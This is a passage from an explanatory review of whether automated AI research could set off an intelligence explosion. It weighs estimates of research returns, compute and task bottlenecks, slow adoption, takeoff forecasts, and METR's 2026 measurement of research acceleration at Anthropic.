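The estimates range from 0.4 to 3.6. Leaving out either of the first two adjustments would bring the central estimate below 1. The doubling in the first step is based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, which gave different results.

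In October 2026, Tadepalli estimated r more directly, using the computing power needed to run an AI system rather than to train it. The power needed to run a system matters more for the feedback loop because it determines how many AI systems the chips can run as researchers. Tadepalli pooled four estimates, which suggest that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff at leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. That gives an r of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

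Tadepalli's model has a second condition, that AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion. The growth rate of efficiency was by far the largest source of uncertainty. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

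Most of the central estimates lie a little above 1, but their ranges extend well below it, so the data can't settle whether the loop would accelerate. In November 2026, after the evaluation group METR reported a speed-up in research at Anthropic, Davidson (2026) moved moderately towards expecting an explosion but wrote in *Updates from METR report* that "it could still go either way".

### How quick and how large

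The value of r doesn't show how far an explosion would go. Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate this by simulating what happens after AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They kept computing power fixed and ran the simulation many times, drawing the inputs at random from wide ranges.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
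|---|---|---|---|
| How many times faster software progress becomes at first | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Doublings in the speed of progress from one doubling of AI labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The company would have 900 times as much research labour, but software progress would become only about eight times as fast, because the AI systems would duplicate one another's work and compete for the same chips. A simple economic calculation gave a speed-up of 15 times, and five AI researchers, when asked directly, gave answers equivalent to about 10. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because earlier, weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

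Estimates of how far software can improve are mostly guesswork. They suppose that training the first such AI would take about 10^28 operations, whereas a human brain performs perhaps 10^24 over 30 years of learning. Matching human learning would therefore make training about ten thousand times as efficient. They think AI could then become 10^4 to 10^10 times as efficient as people, because people learn from little data, much of it irrelevant to their work, and evolution built their brains under tight physical constraints. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

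In 57% of the simulations, AI made at least three years of progress, at the recent rate, within one year. In 18%, it made at least ten years of progress. Three years of progress means roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Three years also separated GPT-2, which could barely stay on a subject, from the first version of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden conclude that, averaged over a year, AI could easily progress more than three times as fast as it recently had, and possibly more than ten times as fast. They don't expect it to progress thirty times as fast without a fundamentally new kind of AI.

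Much of this comes from the initial jump rather than from later acceleration. They assume that software accounts for half of AI progress, so making three years of AI progress through software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. A steady sixfold speed-up would achieve that in a year, and their assumptions give about a 60% chance that the initial speed-up is at least that large. The feedback loop matters more for the faster outcomes. Making the same progress in four months would take a steady eighteenfold speed-up. The initial speed-up has only about a one-in-five chance of being that large, yet three years of progress fit into four months in 41% of the simulations.

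With the median inputs, each doubling at first takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and progress starts to slow once training has become a few orders of magnitude more efficient. With r at 2, by contrast, all the doublings fit into 20 months. Even if r is below 1, AI progress should still speed up a great deal when AI takes over the research, and superintelligence is unlikely to arrive overnight if r is only slightly above 1.

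### Growth that never reaches infinity

In the simple model, r above 1 implies that software efficiency becomes infinite on a particular date. On a graph, the curve approaches but never crosses a vertical line called an asymptote. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field believes this would really happen, since the equation would stop fitting before that date. He also argues that, even mathematically, an asymptote is harder to reach than the economic models suggest.

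One reason is that those models make progress proportional to A raised to the power q, where q = 1+λ−β. (Ord calls this exponent r, but it isn't the same as λ/β. When λ is 1 and β is 0.5, q is 1.5 and λ/β is 2, although both pass 1 at the same point.) With such a formula, all growth that is faster than exponential leads to an asymptote, but some other formulas give faster-than-exponential growth without one. Suppose there are A researchers, and each learns a little from the others, so that each one's output rises with the logarithm of A. Progress is then proportional to A × log A. The percentage growth rate keeps rising forever, but A is still finite on every date.

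A growth formula has an asymptote if the times needed for every small gain, from the present level to infinity, add up to a finite total. Ord admits that A × log A falls within a narrow range, and that a little extra duplication or difficulty would push growth out of it.

His second and more important reason is that the equations assume every improvement goes back into research immediately, whereas a new AI system has to be designed and trained before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it has a minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so there can't be an asymptote, however large the gains become.

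Suppose that r is 2, that each new system takes three months to develop, and that the AI researchers at work during those months are copies of the previous system. Under the simple equation, which leaves out this delay, software efficiency would become infinite after about 20 months. With the delay, software is 28 times as efficient as at the start after 21 months, about 500 times as efficient after 27 months, and two million times after 33. Growth is still far faster than exponential, but it comes later and efficiency never becomes infinite.

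For an asymptote, the generation times have to shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains have to add up to infinity. Larger gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time is infinite and there is no asymptote, however large the gains are. If the times halve with each generation, there is an asymptote even when each generation adds the same small amount.

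In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets both conditions. Suppose AIs working as researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after takes six months. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Real chips wouldn't follow this pattern, because each new generation has taken more labour and capital than the last, and factories can't produce new designs arbitrarily fast.

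Developers could shorten some of the delays. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could cut a training run to a third of its length and still use ten times as much effective compute. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their simulation in which training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, and the results hardly changed. So training time may not prevent a few years of progress from happening in one year. But Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time taken by the whole loop could approach zero. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around it in seconds, but changing those alone soon stops helping. Better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

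Ord therefore thinks an explosion might have several phases. Growth would first be exponential, at the pace of human research. It would become faster than exponential as AI takes over and the generation time falls. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth would settle into a new, much faster exponential, then level off as software approaches its limits.

This makes it difficult to recognise an explosion while it is happening. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the economic models would suggest that it was heading for an asymptote, but growth rates could keep rising by ten percentage points a month forever without reaching one. The outcome depends on the whole future path, and any measurement covers only a short part of it. Ord counts an estimate of r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but he also wants AI companies to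 report their generation times. He adds that AI could be dangerous without an asymptote, since a decade of progress would happen every year if AI made research ten times as fast.

### Software, chip design and chip production

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes the loop in which AI improves its own software from two others, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which it builds more of them.

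| Loop | Delay before an improvement feeds back | What it needs | Estimated chance of accelerating alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a leading system, less for fine-tuning | Chips that already exist | 50% |
| Chip design | Many months | Physical experiments, changes to existing factories, and time to make the new chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Years | Robots, raw materials and new factories | 80% |

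The software loop would probably start first, because the work happens entirely on computers and AI companies can collect data on how their own staff do it. Much of the knowledge needed for chip design passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and researchers have to test new designs and processes in the physical world. A factory could start making a new design within weeks, but judging by the growth in NVIDIA's AI chip sales, it would take about a year to make as many chips as already exist. AI would probably automate chip production last, since robots would have to mine and transport the materials as well as build and run the factories.

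The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. In the past, each time the total effort put into hardware research doubled, the computing power a dollar buys doubled about five times. Davidson and colleagues estimate r for chip design at about 4, after adjusting for the share of that effort that was human thinking, the extra ability AI gains from training on better chips, and diminishing returns. They would go somewhat lower because chip designers may be approaching fundamental limits, but still comfortably above 1.

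In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which makes r equal to 1, and any improvement in the robots raises r above that. Scarce materials could lower r, but new methods have made up for scarcity in the past.

When several loops run together, their values of r add up. A software loop with an r of 0.7 would fizzle out if it ran alone, but adding a chip design loop with an r of 0.5 would bring the total to 1.2, and progress would accelerate. Davidson and colleagues give a 75% chance that software and chip design together would accelerate, and 90% for all three loops. These estimates assume that regulation, conflict and other human obstacles don't interfere. The loops could also fail together, for instance if greater intelligence turned out to be little help with research.

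They also estimate how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits. Software could increase effective compute by about 13 factors of ten, chip design by another six and chip production by another five. Capturing all the sun's energy from space would add nine more. If past trends held, the gain from software alone would equal about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

If r for software is below 1, an intelligence explosion could still happen, but it would need new chips and perhaps new factories. It would take years rather than months and involve many companies and countries instead of possibly just one. An explosion in software alone could happen in existing data centres, with nothing new visible from outside.

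## What could hold the acceleration back

An intelligence explosion in existing data centres would be limited to the chips already there. Those chips would have to run both the AIs doing the research and the experiments that test their ideas. The simple growth equation leaves out the experiments, and it assumes that AI can do every part of the research and that each improvement feeds back immediately. If any of these simplifications is badly wrong, AI research could stall even with r above 1. Companies and governments may also take decades to adapt to what AI can do, but that mostly limits AI's economic effects.

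### Computing power for experiments

Researchers have to train a model with a new method and measure the result to find out whether the method works. A company with a million brilliant AI researchers and no extra chips could plan its experiments much better, but only up to a point. After that, each new discovery would need more experiments than the last, and progress would slow.

How soon this happens depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimises its costs will raise its computing power per researcher by σ%. A high σ means that it can easily use one in place of the other. A σ of zero means that it needs them in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers. With equal weights on the two inputs, the standard formula is:

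research output = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is computing power and L is research labour, and both start at 1. If σ is 0.5, output is 2/(1/K + 1/L). With K still at 1, a hundredfold rise in labour raises output to 1.98, and even unlimited labour can't raise it above 2. If σ is 1, output is the square root of K × L, so the same rise in labour raises output tenfold, and there is no ceiling.

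| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 1,000 | None |

Epoch AI raised the objection using an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, software progress could reach at most five or six times its current speed without more chips. Other estimates from the wider economy imply limits between about 2 and 100 times the current speed.

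Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists typically estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Their estimates also cover the effect of more workers but not of cleverer or faster ones. Long-run estimates are higher than short-run ones, perhaps because firms need time to find methods that suit a new mix of inputs, and fast-thinking AI researchers might find them in days or weeks. Davidson also finds the implied ceilings implausibly low, because he doubts that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold.

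He concludes that σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. Within that range, the exact value makes little difference at first. As the table shows, a hundredfold rise in labour multiplies output by six to ten. The gap becomes very large only after labour has grown by several more factors of ten, so a shortage of chips would probably stop an explosion late on rather than prevent it from starting.

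Another of Davidson's replies would make σ irrelevant. Researchers need experiments, and if software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many. Labour and experiments then grow together, and when both inputs double, output doubles whatever σ is. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are useful, and that those runs also grow more ambitious as software improves. But Davidson points out that over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer experiments near that size, yet software progress didn't slow down.

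Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using data on staff, wages and computing power at four AI companies: OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They estimated how much the companies raised computing power per employee as computing power became cheaper relative to wages.

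They estimated σ at 2.58 when they counted operations, which implies that labour could easily replace computing power, but at −0.10 when they counted experiments of frontier size. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

An invented example shows how the same history can support both a high and a low σ. Suppose a laboratory's staff grows tenfold, its research computing power and its largest training run both grow a thousandfold, and the price of an operation relative to wages falls to a tenth of its earlier level. Operations per employee have risen a hundredfold in response to a tenfold fall in price, which gives a σ of 2. But a frontier experiment now takes a thousand times as many operations, so it costs a hundred times as much relative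 to wages. The laboratory can run only as many of these experiments as before, which is a tenth as many per employee. That tenfold fall in response to a hundredfold rise in price gives a σ of 0.5.

Whether an explosion is possible depends heavily on which version is right. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as in the simple equation. If σ is exactly 1, the returns are multiplied by labour's share of the weight. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give computing power about two-thirds of the weight, which cuts the returns to roughly a third of their size and puts them below 1. If σ is below 1, acceleration can't continue indefinitely unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could cause an explosion unaided, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.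 Even so, a σ slightly below 1 would leave room for a very large speed-up before progress slowed.

There is too little data to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed, from one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI that year, with 90% of research and development computing power going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, the estimate based on frontier experiments could be badly wrong, because Whitfill and Wu in effect assumed that the number of such experiments never changed.

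Their higher estimate is also uncertain, because it drops to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing power another way. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but the drop crosses the threshold that determines whether an explosion is possible in their model.

Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and propose an experiment in which a laboratory would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, then compare their progress. To save money, the laboratory could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

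Davidson tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, and nobody has the evidence to narrow that range much.

### Research tasks that AI can't yet do

Even with plenty of chips, AI might be unable to do some part of the research. Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks, all of which the company needs. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a chip does on those tasks. For an explosion to happen, both have to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other.

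If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit research output. Tadepalli's central value for the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61. At that value, if AI can do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour raises research output only about sixfold, even when all the human researchers move to the other half. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times what people could produce alone. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the slowest-improving activities come to make up most of the total cost.

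If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks, and its total research effort is limited to what its people and existing AI labour can supply together. Greater efficiency enlarges the AI workforce, much as population growth enlarges a human one.

The estimate of 1.07 for r measures the returns to efficiency. To estimate the returns to capability, Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The spread of lengths among METR's test tasks suggests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in the horizon to better software and the rest to more computing power.

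| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Returns to capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |

A capability figure of 3.45 means that each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the ceiling set by human-only tasks about elevenfold, when twofold would be enough. Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough in the 49% of simulations that exploded. In another 37%, only capability did, in 7% only efficiency did, and in the remaining 7% neither did. So if an explosion fails in this model, the likely reason is that the efficiency of running AI improves too slowly, rather than that people remain necessary.

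That conclusion depends on Tadepalli's questionable assumption that an AI system can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. An experienced researcher may need only a minute to see that an experiment isn't worth running, but that judgment might be harder for AI than a week of programming. If many important tasks are like this, the capability estimate is too high.

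Other omissions make the 49% hard to use as a forecast. The model leaves out the first bottleneck, computing power for experiments. It also leaves out a possible source of acceleration, because it assumes that AI never automates all of the research, however good it becomes. It treats an AI with better judgement than any human researcher as only more efficient, which excludes the kind of explosion that some forecasters consider most likely.

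Cunningham and colleagues describe how progress might look if AI helped with only some parts of the work. Suppose that training a system involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and that AI can improve only one of them. Costs would fall quickly at first, but even if AI made that process free, the total could at most halve. The laboratory's progress would speed up, then stall until AI could help with the other process too.

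Some researchers expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and least with designing new kinds of model. Test results published by AI companies in 2026 partly fit this. The models generally did better on optimisation problems than people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but the models seldom solved complex debugging problems.

### Retraining and scale

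An AI that could do all the research would still have to wait while its successor trained. If training takes three months, only four generations fit into a year. To make ten years of progress in that year, each generation would have to be two and a half years ahead of the one before. As Ord showed, such a delay rules out infinite growth but not very fast growth.

Eth and Davidson treat training time and fixed computing power as the two main obstacles to a software explosion, and think there are plausible ways around both. To reduce delays from training, a company can shorten its training runs and fine-tune its existing model between them. Both methods have drawbacks, since a shorter run uses less computing power and fine-tuning leaves the basic design unchanged. But a company could accept those drawbacks, so retraining seems more likely to slow an explosion than to prevent one.

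Some methods prove useful only in large training runs, and this problem could be harder to get around. Suppose a new method saves nothing in a small test, half the computing power in a run a thousand times larger, and nine-tenths in one a million times larger. Researchers who relied on small tests would discard it. Davidson hopes that AI could learn what it needs from ever smaller experiments, but that approach works badly for methods like this.

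There is evidence that methods whose benefit depends on scale have been very important. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language-model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the largest scale. According to Tadepalli, the innovations they covered made training 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, with scale-dependent ones accounting for a factor of 2,700. Because the gains multiply, the others account for a factor of only about 2.6, or roughly 9% a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same group's estimate that the main stage of training became 2.5 times as efficient each year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale.

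If computing power stopped growing, training runs would stop getting larger, and laboratories would lose whatever part of past progress came from larger runs. Using 9% a year in Tadepalli's calculation lowers the returns to efficiency from 1.07 to about 0.1, far too low for an explosion. This estimate is surely too pessimistic, because researchers could still look for methods that suit the largest runs their chips allow. Davidson and Houlden allowed for the same problem more mildly when they lowered their estimate of r from 3 to 1.7.

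Progress in running models efficiently, as opposed to training them, better supports the case for an explosion. The computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Tadepalli considers this the most relevant measure, but the estimate comes from a small set of openly available models over a short period, during which developers were also getting more chips.

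### How strong the loop was in 2026

Because the limits interact, separate estimates of them are hard to combine. Cunningham and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking how much a better AI model adds to research in practice, whatever the limits are. They measured ability in points on Epoch AI's broad capabilities index. On past trends, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and doubling research effort has roughly doubled software efficiency. So for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips, each 4.5-point gain must at least double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

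Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at around 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on what companies have reported about how much AI helps their engineers. At that rate, a gain of 4.5 points raises research effort by only about half, so the loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration. But the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will soon be high enough.

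They call the calculation very rough. It relies heavily on what engineers say about their own productivity, and it assumes that research effort has roughly tripled each year. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing much faster than the calculation assumes, and software progress hasn't sped up to match, the threshold is higher than 15%.

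Two of the paper's authors summed up the evidence on bottlenecks in a research note for METR (2026). An acceleration could die out for lack of data, computing power or experiments, or because AI's skills turned out to be too specialised, but they didn't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming. METR later reported faster progress at Anthropic, but this doesn't settle the matter because the company wasn't working with a fixed stock of chips.

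### Slow adoption in the wider economy

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so AI could be normal in their sense and still transform society. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

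In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) described four stages between a better AI model and its full economic effect. Researchers improve the methods, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with the products, and finally whole organisations change to suit them. He expects the last stage to take decades, and thinks it has hardly begun even in software engineering.

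His main precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and kept everything else the same, which achieved little. They took about 40 years to work out that they could take power to wherever they needed it and rearrange the whole factory around an assembly line. That also required new labour laws and changes in how they trained and hired workers.

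Software engineering shows why a faster tool can make less difference than people expect. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. If AI did all the coding instantly and nothing else changed, the same team would complete only one and a half times as many projects. Narayanan thinks the other two-thirds may even be growing.

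Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that supports the same conclusion. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

This is good evidence that AI's economic effects can lag far behind its abilities. It is much weaker evidence about the pace of research inside AI companies, where the delays should be shortest. An AI company can start using a new model before anyone outside has seen it, without having to persuade customers and with few outside rules on its research. Narayanan acknowledged this limit in his keynote, saying his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement.

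He has separate reasons for doubting that self-improvement would lead quickly to superintelligence. He accepts that it might soon make AI much faster and more efficient, because computers can check such gains automatically. But nobody knows how to test creativity properly, and he expects AI to improve more slowly at things it can't check. Some limits lie outside the laboratory. A cancer drug designed by a superintelligent AI would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

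Narayanan's latest comments respond to a chart from Anthropic showing how much of its research work AI has automated. He argues that automating tasks isn't the same as automating the whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. People can hand AI the tasks they can specify clearly, but they will still have to do the work between tasks that is hard to formalise. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole, by most measures, has slowed down. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

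Narayanan therefore expects no sudden change even if AI automates every task that people can define. Tadepalli's capability estimate instead suggests that human-only work is shrinking fast enough for an explosion, but it uses clearly defined tasks, so it can't test Narayanan's claim about the work between them. Narayanan values the human bottleneck because it keeps people in control. He thinks a fully closed loop, with no people in it, would be a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

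Research could therefore speed up sharply while the economy changes little. Dean Ball's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes a future in which automated research makes AI improve dramatically faster, but most of the public and policymakers hardly notice at first. Commentators would say that the promised revolution had failed to arrive. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving its own software but not at most other work. The public would then have less to notice.

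Slow adoption could still hold back the laboratories, because they would earn less from AI and have less to spend on chips. For now, investors cover much of that spending, so the amount depends on AI's expected earnings as well as its current ones. If investors cut their funding, feedback loops that need new chips and factories would slow down far more than a software explosion that took only a few months.

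## How long a takeoff would last: forecasts and the speed-up measured in 2026

Forecasting the length of a takeoff requires weighing the feedback loop against everything that could hold it back. For years forecasters largely guessed the inputs, because outsiders could see little of how much AI was speeding up research inside AI companies. In November 2026 METR published an estimate of the speed-up based on eleven weeks at Anthropic, and several forecasters revised their views within days.

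### Forecasts before the measurement

In Davidson's 2023 model, a takeoff lasts from when AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks until it can do all of them. Its length depends on how much more effective compute AI needs to do all the tasks, and on how fast effective compute grows. If AI needed 10,000 times as much and effective compute grew tenfold a year, the takeoff would last four years. In the model, growth also speeds up during the takeoff, because AI that can do part of the work helps to improve chips and software and attracts more investment. Davidson's median estimate was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5.

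The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a much faster scenario, *AI 2027*, in 2025. Its takeoff forecast put about a year between the arrival of AI that could do all of a leading company's programming and the arrival of superintelligence. *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading it as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", which is faster than the group thought most likely. While the group was writing the scenario, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028. Other members' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

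In December 2025 the group released the AI Futures Model, a simulation with three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all the coding. In the second, it improves at research taste, meaning judgement about which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, until it becomes a superhuman AI researcher. A company would then rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The third stage runs from there to superintelligence. Its length depends mainly on whether AI gets better at research faster than new ideas get harder to find, much as the simple growth equation depends on whether r is above 1.

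Much of the difference between Davidson's three years and the single year in *AI 2027* comes from where they start counting. *AI 2027* starts when AI can do all the programming at an AI company, and by then AI can probably do far more than the fifth of all cognitive tasks at which Davidson starts. The forecasts also moved in both directions. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

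### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

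The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Most of the tests behind it have clear goals and checkable answers. A chart from METR's assessment, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reproduced in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), shows Anthropic's score rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

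Other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

Including unreleased internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend.

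METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the speed-up were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. It also warned that the link between test scores and broader ability is uncertain, and that Anthropic's models were nearing the maximum score on more and more of the tests.

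METR was less sure of the cause of the current acceleration, but guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. Other factors probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025, though METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. AI still couldn't, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

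Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

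Anthropic's own figures lend the estimate some support. In August, the company said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

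There is good evidence that scores at Anthropic rose faster after October 2025, though the size of the change is uncertain. The 80% attributed to AI is a guess by people who saw evidence that others can't assess.

### From a doubled pace to ten times the research labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, because their work is only one input. Cotra (2026) estimated the researchers' speed-up in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

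Cotra starts from effective compute. METR found that training compute hadn't grown any faster, so better software must account for the whole acceleration. If software and training compute had each contributed half of the earlier growth in effective compute, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the growth rate, since ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. If software had contributed two-thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra puts the figure at about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

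Next she assumes that researchers and the computing power for their experiments matter equally:

pace of software progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power grows only at its old rate, speeding up software progress requires multiplying labour by the square of the speed-up. Doubling the pace takes four times as much labour as there would otherwise have been, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

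Her last assumption is that ideas get harder to find. A faster pace uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before. AI therefore has to provide more and more labour just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, the labour speed-up would be perhaps tenfold, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

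A tenfold speed-up of labour in this sense would help more than giving every researcher nine colleagues, because the colleagues would duplicate work and have to coordinate. Cotra compares it to living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly defines a fourfold speed-up as one where Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but technical staff who did four hours' work in every hour. The essay, which came out before METR's assessment, called a speed-up of that size very unlikely.

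Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate, but this is weak confirmation. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and question framing. METR's previous research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

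Counts of code give a firmer but much lower estimate of the speed-up. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming a line of the new code is worth as much as a line of the old, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. Coding is only part of research, and Kwa didn't claim that progress had also risen eightfold.

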